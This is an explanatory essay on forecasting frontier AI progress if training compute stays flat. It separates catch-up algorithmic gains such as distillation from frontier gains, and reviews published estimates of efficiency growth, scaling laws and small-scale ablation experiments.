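# Projecting frontier AI progress with training compute held flat and catch-up gains excluded

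## Effective compute, catch-up gains and what flat compute means

Developers train today's leading AI systems by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Over the past decade, the results have improved for two broad reasons. Developers have used far more computation in each training run, and researchers have found methods and data that get more out of each unit of computation. More computation requires chips, electricity and money. Better methods and data, which the literature usually calls algorithmic progress, seem to require mainly ideas. Many forecasts of AI therefore assume that if the supply of hardware stopped growing, better algorithms would still improve the best models, only more slowly.

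Any estimate of how much more slowly frontier AI would progress with flat compute depends on what the published rates of algorithmic progress measure. The most commonly quoted rate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. This rate describes matching an earlier model with less compute, so a developer can't use it directly to predict the likely improvement over the best existing model on the same hardware as last year. Some of the measured savings come from imitating existing models, and some appear only while compute keeps growing.

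### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas outside the final training run, and inference compute is what is used to run a trained model.

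More training compute improves models in a fairly regular way, described by what researchers call scaling laws. Improvement is usually measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Part of the loss is irreducible, because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls as a power of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in small-scale experiments with a modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. Because improvement comes from multiplying compute, researchers describe compute in multiples and logarithms, and a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute is often close to a straight line.

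### The efficiency multiplier and effective compute

The efficiency multiplier of a new method, also called compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same ability. If a new method trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches the old one trained with 4 × 10²⁴, the multiplier is 4. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of compute because it may change with scale.

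Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier. The idea goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI. They measured how much compute later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Methods from 2018 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet, and methods from 2019 needed 44 times less. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, so Hernandez and Brown multiplied 300,000 by 25 and estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. This means that matching the models of 2018 by scaling up 2012 methods, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", would have taken about 7.5 million times as much compute as was used in 2012.

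Nobody ran that experiment. The calculation multiplies 300,000, which describes the largest training runs of 2018, by 25, which describes savings in reaching an accuracy that a 2012 model had already achieved. This assumes that savings on an old task that needs little compute carry over to the newest tasks, which need the most. Hernandez and Brown knew this and called that part of their paper speculative, but the field has kept making the same assumption.

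Products become sums when one takes logarithms, which gives the identity behind most projections:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency,

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. The same sum drives the formula that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive for time horizon, the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs for it, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In their formula the growth of time horizon equals the sum multiplied by a factor for how strongly time horizon responds to training compute.

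Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), the source of the usual efficiency figure, estimates that efficiency grows 3× a year. Multiplying these rates gives 15× annual growth in effective compute. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), that is 1.18 a year, with 0.70 from compute and 0.48 from efficiency. If training compute is held flat and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, progress continues at 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, about 41% of the previous pace.

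Gundlach and colleagues observe that many forecasts assume smooth exponential efficiency gains at any level of compute. The 41% figure is right only if all of the threefold gain reaches the frontier and none of it depended on compute growing.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Researchers can measure it from release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates, and Scher's analysis gives 16× to 60× a year. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms raise the best available capabilities, for a given path of compute. It is much harder to measure because it involves a counterfactual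 like the one Hernandez and Brown imagined, in which someone in 2012 used far more compute than anyone actually did.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because once a model exists, competitors know that what it does is possible, and details of the method may leak. They can also use the model itself. The clearest case is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger or larger one. A small example shows why the gains from distillation saturate.

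Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the most anyone has used. A year later, a rival trains a "student" on this model's answers and matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP. The year after, another developer does the same with 10²³, a hundredfold efficiency gain in two years. If someone then uses the full 10²⁵ FLOP on the newest recipe, effective compute is, taken literally, 100 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁷ FLOP, and a scaling law would predict a far stronger model. But the training material consists of the old model's answers, and a student that already reproduces them gains nothing from more copying, so the best model available is no better than it was two years before. In a footnote to *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that if no run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't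 make higher ones reachable with the same 10²⁵. Ho also notes that estimates of training compute usually count the student's run and leave out the larger model's, which overstates the reduction.

The ceiling is clear for pure copying but less obvious when developers use existing models to write and filter training data. Still, the example settles whether estimates of progress should include distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) leaves them out of its main estimate. That makes little sense for measuring catch-up, since followers copy whatever models they can access. It is the right choice for measuring frontier progress at fixed compute, though outsiders often cannot tell which models developers distilled.

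Catch-up rates are still relevant to the frontier, because the same improvement can help both small and large developers. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, lets a small developer match last year's best performance at lower cost and lets the largest developer go further on the same budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. On a chart of performance against investment, the access effect shifts the curve left and the performance effect shifts it up. If every efficiency gain worked like the optimiser, with the same multiplier at every scale, the catch-up rate and the frontier rate would be equal.

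Hernandez and Brown argue that catch-up records understate progress at the frontier, because a capability enters the record only once some model has it, and the record leaves out the breakthroughs that made it possible. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and no catch-up series includes that gain. They concluded that a factor of 25 was probably too low. The argument is strong where a new capability arrived with a new method, as in Go, but it is harder to say how far it applies to language models that mostly share one architecture.

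A catch-up rate is evidence about the frontier rate, but it can overstate or understate it. Effective compute is a single number, so it cannot separate the two rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built around effective compute, lists this among its limitations, noting that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the range of attainable ones.

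### Gains that grow with scale

The other deduction has nothing to do with copying. Draw ability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does:

ability = k × log(compute) + b.

An innovation that raises b shifts the whole line up without changing its slope. This gain is scale-invariant, meaning the multiplier is the same for small and huge runs. An innovation that raises k produces a scale-dependent gain because it makes the line steeper, so the multiplier rises with compute.

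Suppose a new method's line is 25% steeper than the old one and the two cross at 10²¹ FLOP. At the crossing point, both methods need the same amount of compute. To match the new method at 10²³ FLOP, the old one would need 3.2 times as much compute, and at 10²⁵ it would need ten times as much. This multiplier is the ratio of training compute to compute at the crossing point, raised to the power 0.25. If training compute grows 5× a year, the multiplier grows about 1.5× a year, even if nobody invents anything new. An analyst who attributes all gains not explained by compute growth to algorithmic progress would report a 50% annual gain. If compute stops growing, the multiplier stays constant.

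*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme version. In the conventional model, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms raise capability without limit. The paper's alternative is min(A, T) × T. While A is smaller than T, algorithmic improvements raise capability as much as they do in the conventional model. If T is fixed, capability stops at T² once A reaches T, however much the algorithms improve after that.

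Distillation and scale-dependent gains thus both fail to sustain frontier progress at fixed compute, but for different reasons. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability and doesn't go beyond that level. A steeper scaling curve does produce better frontier models, and has probably produced many of the best ones, but it keeps doing so only if training compute keeps rising. Removing all distilled models from the data therefore doesn't correct for scale dependence, and measurements of gains at one fixed scale may still include distillation.

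The correction a published rate needs depends on how the rate was estimated. A series that tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability will include gains from copying, but growing budgets at the frontier do not inflate it, because every model in the series has the same ability. In statistical estimates that pool models of all sizes, the risk is instead that gains from scale are counted as gains over time, because compute and release date rise together.

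Researchers disagree about how much of the gains depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left changes in slope out of its main model because fits to historical data suggested that they hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new architectures and concluded that such changes account for most of the gains they could reconstruct. Cunningham and colleagues accept that result but suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because their budgets kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. If compute stayed flat for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. If so, the historical mix of gains is a poor guide to what they would find, and deducting every scale-dependent gain would underestimate progress.

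### Three versions of flat compute

"Flat compute" is ambiguous. In the mildest sense, only the largest training run stops growing, and a laboratory may keep adding experiments. Epoch AI compared three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute spending at each. If the final run were fixed and everything else kept growing, researchers could keep finding improvements at roughly the usual rate, and the main deductions would be for copying and scale dependence.

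A stricter assumption holds all research compute flat, including compute for experiments, in which case the discovery of new algorithms may slow or stop. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute, with the long-run growth rate of efficiency proportional to the growth rate of that compute. If experiment compute stays flat in their model, efficiency still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. They call the assumption contestable because it gives no role to extra researchers, human or artificial. By contrast, Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations used in LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, a cap on each project's compute is a looser constraint than a fixed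 total, which also limits how many projects can run at once.

The strictest version of flat compute also fixes inference compute. This used to matter little, but many models now improve their answers by working through a problem at length, which uses inference compute, and laboratories run AI agents as programmers and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. As that shift shows, a laboratory can change how it divides its compute even if the total is fixed. With a fixed stock of chips, it could still enlarge its biggest training run for a while by taking compute from other work.

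Analysts expect compute growth to slow, though not to freeze exactly as described. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that bigger projects take longer to bring into use. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. They estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, affecting a laboratory's total stock first and its largest run only later. The length of training runs also limits growth. Epoch AI finds that runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year and should reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Laboratories have also been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and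 3× for OpenAI, whereas the dashboard shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5× a year. A few firms can outpace total supply only until they hold a large share of it. Epoch AI notes that their growth then depends more directly on chip production.

On these figures, compute growth of 2× or 3× a year is more plausible in the near future than no growth. A complete freeze is a limiting case, useful because it sets the compute term in the growth identity to zero, leaving only the efficiency term.

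### The surviving share

What is still missing is a way to express how much of a quoted rate is left after the deductions. The literature has no standard term for this. Call it the surviving share:

surviving share = log(yearly frontier gain at fixed compute) ÷ log(quoted yearly rate).

The frontier gain at fixed compute is the improvement in the best attainable model when nobody uses more compute than before, expressed as an efficiency multiplier. Suppose the quoted rate is 3× a year and the frontier gain is 1.3× a year. Efficiency gains multiply from year to year, so the two rates should be compared using logarithms. Log 1.3 ÷ log 3 is 0.24, so the frontier gain is 24% of the quoted rate on a log scale, not the 43% obtained by dividing 1.3 by 3. At 1.3× a year, it takes a little over four years to reach the 3× gain that the quoted rate gives in one. Over ten years, the quoted rate compounds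 to a factor of about 59,000, and 1.3× a year compounds to about 14.

If the share were 100%, the whole quoted rate would carry over to the frontier, and if it were zero, the best model would stop improving. The share could exceed 100% if Hernandez and Brown are right that catch-up records miss the largest breakthroughs.

The surviving share depends on the rate in its denominator, and quoted rates vary a good deal. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists several: a halving of required compute every eight months, which is 2.8× a year; about 4× a year, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and about 3× a year, from a study of prices. Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay, which includes post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial pass through its data), is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Against 10×, the same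 frontier gain of 1.3× gives a surviving share of 11%. The frontier gain is the same in both calculations, so a surviving share means little unless the rate is quoted with it.

The earlier projection had compute growing 5× and efficiency 3× a year, so freezing compute left 41% of the former pace of progress. If 24% of the efficiency growth survives, about 10% of the former pace remains.

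## What the records of released models show

Nearly every quoted rate of algorithmic progress comes from records of released models. Anson Ho collected these rates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found central estimates from 3× to 20× a year, with error bars from about 1.1× to 300×. The largest training runs grew over most of the period these records cover, so analysts rarely see the frontier advance on fixed compute. Any estimate of progress at fixed compute depends on an assumption about how much of the past improvement came from compute.

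### The quoted rates and what they measure

The figure of 3× a year goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which now matters mainly as history. Ho and colleagues took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to their loss. N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the release date in years:

loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

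The constants A and B differ from benchmark to benchmark. As t rises, the same N and D give a lower loss, just as if the developer had used a larger model and more data, and a and b determine how much extra compute would give the same improvement. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI attributes 60–95% of the gains to compute and training data and 5–40% to new algorithms. It estimates that the arrival of the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

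Later work has weakened this estimate. A rerun on updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The equation also assumes that every developer has the same algorithms on the same date, which Ho now calls clearly false. According to Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, the growth rate may be overstated about ninefold, though the bias could also run the other way. A ninefold correction would reduce 3× a year to 1.13×.

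Later estimates use newer models and capture some post-training, but all of them probably reflect mostly pretraining, since developers publish little about post-training compute. The table compares the estimates. Its last column does not come from any of these sources. It repeats the earlier 41% calculation for each rate, and assumes that training compute had been growing 5× a year and then stopped growing, and that the whole quoted rate carries over to the frontier.

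| Estimate | What it covers | Rate a year | Pace left at flat compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | 41% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3× (2× to 40×) | 41% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Record-setting models, distilled ones left out | 6× (1× to 50×) | 53% |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 59% |
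| Scher, median | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 63% |
| Scher, weighted mean | The same models | 60× | 72% |

Estimates of the rate differ twentyfold, but the projected pace ranges only from 41% to 72%. The choice of row matters less than the assumption that the whole rate carries over, which Ho gives a reason to doubt. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and 10× a year over six years is a factor of a million. Ho finds it hard to see how the several design changes between the two models could be worth that much, and suspects that better data and growing scale account for much of the measured rate.

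### Scher's lines through ever cheaper models

Ho's name for the simplest method is "lines on a graph", and Scher's analysis, which MIRI published on 24 December 2025, is the fullest example. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. The procedure has four steps:

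1. Pick a score on the index, such as 30, and list every model that reaches it in order of release.
2. Keep the earliest model, and keep a later one only if it used less training compute than all those before it.
3. Plot the compute of the remaining models on a log scale against release date and fit a straight line. Its slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.
4. Repeat for scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five, and combine the slopes.

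The median slope is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×, giving more weight to scores with more models on the line and none to scores of 50 and above.

The slopes vary widely between scores. Six of the nine in the weighted mean are between 9× and 26×, and the other three are 70×, 210× and almost 30,000×. The last comes from the line for a score of 45, which covers less than seven months and begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher points out that nobody improved algorithms by an order of magnitude in that week. Recalculating from Scher's table without this line lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25× but barely changes the median, so the median of 16× is the more robust figure.

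As a sanity check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and did better on the tests, with roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute against 8.6 × 10²⁴. At 60× a year, an elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so extra inference compute offset some of the saving in training compute. By Scher's count, it wrote about 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to complete the index, while the older model wrote 8.5 million.

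The main critic in the comments was Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper with Ho. Shah suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. He thought their developers had used compute to make up for weak algorithms, so catching up with them was unusually easy and was weak evidence about catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher removed both models and got 44× and 16×. Shah conceded the point, but thought it telling that what was probably a single model could move the mean that much.

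Shah also argued that a method whose slopes run from about 1× to tens of thousands cannot be reliable. Scher replied that the spread undermines any particular number, but that even the lower slopes mostly exceed 3×. Shah also thought the slopes were too steep because later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training, and more of them are reasoning models. Scher added that OpenAI's o1 is missing from the data because no good estimate of its compute exists. It probably reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, so including it would flatten that line. They eventually agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and Shah found 16× to 26× reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

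DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that the least training compute used to reach 65 by 29 September 2026 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

The deadline has passed, but the forecast can't be clearly resolved because the index changed in the meantime. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis removed three of the ten tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. The top score was 73 on the old version and 50 on the new one, according to the news site The Decoder. On 6 August the best model of any size, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If the forecast's score of 65 is applied to the new version, no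 model had reached it less than eight weeks before the deadline. On 4 September Artificial Analysis changed the tests again, dropping the science test GPQA Diamond and doubling the weight of private questions. Someone could still settle the forecast by running the old tests on the small models of 2026 and estimating their compute, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the frontier. Shah's interval lies inside Scher's, and both forecasts concern the cost of matching a 2025 model. Both copying and better methods can lower that cost.

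### The capability frontier and the frontier of algorithmic quality

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses flat compute more directly, because Ho's team tried to separate the two causes of improvement among the best models. They first put 179 models on a common scale by jointly fitting 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the score of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

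Ho's team split that figure using their straight line, ability = k × log(compute) + b, with natural logarithms, and treated b as a model's algorithmic quality. Because compute grew as algorithms improved, fitting one line to all models would overstate the effect of compute. They therefore estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. A model's b is then its ability minus k × log(compute).

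How fast b has risen depends on which models one follows. Among models that set a new record for ability when they came out (the capability frontier), b rose by 0.297 a year, which corresponds to needing e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, less compute each year for the same ability. Among models that set a new record for b, whatever their size or ability (the frontier of algorithmic quality), the rate was about 9× a year.

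| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b a year | Capability frontier | Algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

The two frontiers differ because a developer can set a record by using more compute, even without the best recipe. If compute stopped growing, the developers with the largest budgets would have a strong incentive to adopt the best recipes found at any size, and the 9× figure might then be the better guide. This would hold only if those recipes also work in very large training runs and do not depend on copying a larger model.

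Ho's team excluded distilled models from the main analysis because they wanted to know how ability depends on the compute of the final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Including distilled models, which added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family, lowered the estimated rate from 6× to 5×, and b still rose by about 0.3 a year.

Distillation may still matter at the frontier. Ho's team think OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They also expect that many recent models learned from synthetic data, though they could not determine how much. The sample meant to exclude distilled models therefore probably still includes some.

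The multiplier is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Estimating k from all models at once gives k = 0.22 and a multiplier of 2.7× at the capability frontier, while an ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20×. A projection with flat compute needs only the yearly rise in b, which is how much ability increases in a year when compute stays constant. The methods agree much better on this figure. It is 0.21 units a year with k estimated from all models, 0.30 in the main analysis and 0.37 in the ordinary regression. Progress would therefore continue at 38%, 54% or 67% of its former pace of 0.55 units a year.

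The main result is also consistent with reported growth in compute. If b contributed 0.30 of the 0.55, compute contributed the other 0.25. At k = 0.168, that implies compute grew about 4.5× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models.

The paper also converts its scale to time horizon, using a fit that explains 85% of the variation. At 0.55 units a year, the time horizon doubles about every four months. At 0.30, it would double every seven and a half months. The uncertainty is large, however. Across the three LLaMA families, the gain at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which corresponds to doubling times from nearly two years down to under five months.

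All of these figures assume that the rise in b is independent of scale, which sets the surviving share at 100%. The paper converts its entire 6× into a gain at fixed compute because its equation lets algorithms shift the line but not change its slope. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so part of the recent rise in b relied on more inference compute. Developers could not have kept adding inference compute under the strictest version of flat compute.

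### Compute's share of frontier performance

A much larger data set seems to point the other way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with scores corrected for guessing and expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. They fitted the equation

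log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, a company's lasting advantage over others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute.

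Dividing the period effect by the coefficient on compute converts it to an efficiency multiplier. From the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025), the multiplier is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the two periods are about twenty months apart, so this is roughly 3.4× a year, near the old estimate of 3×. But the coefficient for the middle period is already 0.702, so on this measure all of the shared gain came before the middle of 2024.

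At the frontier, compute has grown by far more than that multiplier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which they summarise as 80–90% of frontier performance. They infer that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing as it has.

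Efficiency mattered far more at the bottom of the scale. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this fall. When small developers are included, the fall was about 8,000-fold. Minitron 4B is an example of a gain that could not lift the frontier, because Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs. The 10^21.4 figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

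The contrast between frontier and follower is plausible, but the 80–90% figure is weaker than it looks. It is a share of a model's score, not of the improvement between models. The logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the share of a score attributed to compute depends on the chosen starting point. The change between two models doesn't. Log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and the regression attributes 2.9 of this to compute, 0.7 to shared progress, 0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to GPT-4.5 being inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Compute accounts for more than the whole gain, and the large negative remainder suggests that the equation fits this model badly.

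The period effect is also an average over models of every size, most of them small and far from the frontier. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on narrower samples and printed the coefficients in an appendix without converting them to multipliers. Their own formula gives the following:

| Sample | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared efficiency gain, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
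| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| The 61 smaller of these | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| The 61 larger of these | 0.47 | 51× |

For the large models, which matter most here, the shared gain is 51×, compared with 7.5× in the full sample, and extra compute has a much smaller effect. The 51× estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 61 models. Moving each coefficient by one standard error in opposite directions gives anything from 8× to over 1,000×. Still, when the large-model coefficients are applied to the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5, about two-thirds, and shared progress for 0.8.

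The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on a third-party guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used inputs from the website LifeArchitect.ai that imply 10^27.6 FLOP, eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the growth was about 630-fold or less. Compute's contribution then drops from 2.9 to at most 2.2 with the full-sample coefficient, and to about 1.3, half of the gain, with the large-model coefficient.

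To address this weakness, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which makes DeepSeek V3 the top model, and again found compute to be the main driver. But they put DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about sixteen times the 3.8 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's data for its successor, V3.2-Exp. The gap is probably because they multiply tokens by a model's total parameters, whereas DeepSeek V3 uses only a small part of its parameters on each token. With the successor's figure, compute grew only about fivefold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 and explains less than a third of the rise in score. Some of that rise was catch-up, since DeepSeek V3 trailed the best proprietary models, but the model is still weak evidence for the claim that compute explains nearly everything.

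In another test that bears on scale dependence, they let the coefficient on compute vary by period to see whether new methods had made the line steeper. They found no statistically significant change. The estimate rose 25%, from 0.64 to 0.80, but the standard error was larger than the increase. An increase of that size would matter a great deal at the frontier, and the data can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

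The part of the argument that holds up is that compute contributed a large part of the frontier gains among non-reasoning models, probably between half and all of those gains. If only shared progress would continue without more compute, the pace would fall to about 30% of what it was, with either set of coefficients. That is lower than the estimates from the Rosetta Stone data, but those include reasoning models, and Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress looks less dependent on scale when they add ten reasoning models to their data.

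### Comparing models with the same compute

One can also compare models from different years that used about the same amount of training compute, without running a regression. Ho makes one such comparison, between GPT-3, released in 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Ho estimates from this that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year.

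In an appendix, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does the same thing systematically at 19 levels of training compute. For each level, Ho's team gathered the models within a factor of √2 and fitted a line through those that set a new record for ability at that level. The yearly gains range from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4, or 73% of the overall trend.

This comparison holds compute fixed for one developer while everyone else's grows, so it doesn't directly measure progress at flat compute. When OpenAI built gpt-oss-20b, the largest runs were using more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3. A developer training with little compute in 2025 could use far larger models to write and filter training data, and could borrow methods that others had tested in much bigger runs. If the whole field had stopped at GPT-3's compute in 2020, none of that help would have existed.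 The same objection applies at every level of compute except the highest, where no larger model exists to learn from.

At the two highest compute levels, both around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ability rose by 1.2 units a year, more than twice the overall trend. This is weak evidence that the frontier sped up at constant compute, because each trend line is based on three models and the two levels are so close that they probably share some of them. The gains also came just as reasoning training was spreading, and Ho considers the public data on post-training compute too limited to show a growth trend. The faster gains could have come from a new technique that developers can introduce only once.

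The released models therefore suggest that roughly 30% to 70% of the former pace would remain if compute stopped growing, provided that past gains did not depend on larger runs elsewhere or on rising scale. Release records can't show whether that condition holds, because the models with the newest methods mostly also used the most compute. Ho's team wanted to measure the yearly gain separately for small and large compute budgets to see whether it grows with scale. They gave up because they lacked enough data on frontier models trained at widely different levels of compute.

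## Experiments that compare old and new algorithms at fixed compute

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale by training old and new designs themselves with the same compute. They then don't have to guess at undisclosed compute, and they know what data each model was trained on. The weakness of these experiments is that they are small. The largest published runs of this kind used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about fifty million times as much.

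### Swapping components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that each replaced one component of a Transformer with an alternative and left the rest alone. The model had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each version, they retuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reduce its loss to 5.3, the lowest level that all of them reached.

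| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

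If these savings were independent, multiplying them would give their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, position encoding, rescaling and schedule. The separate savings multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one.

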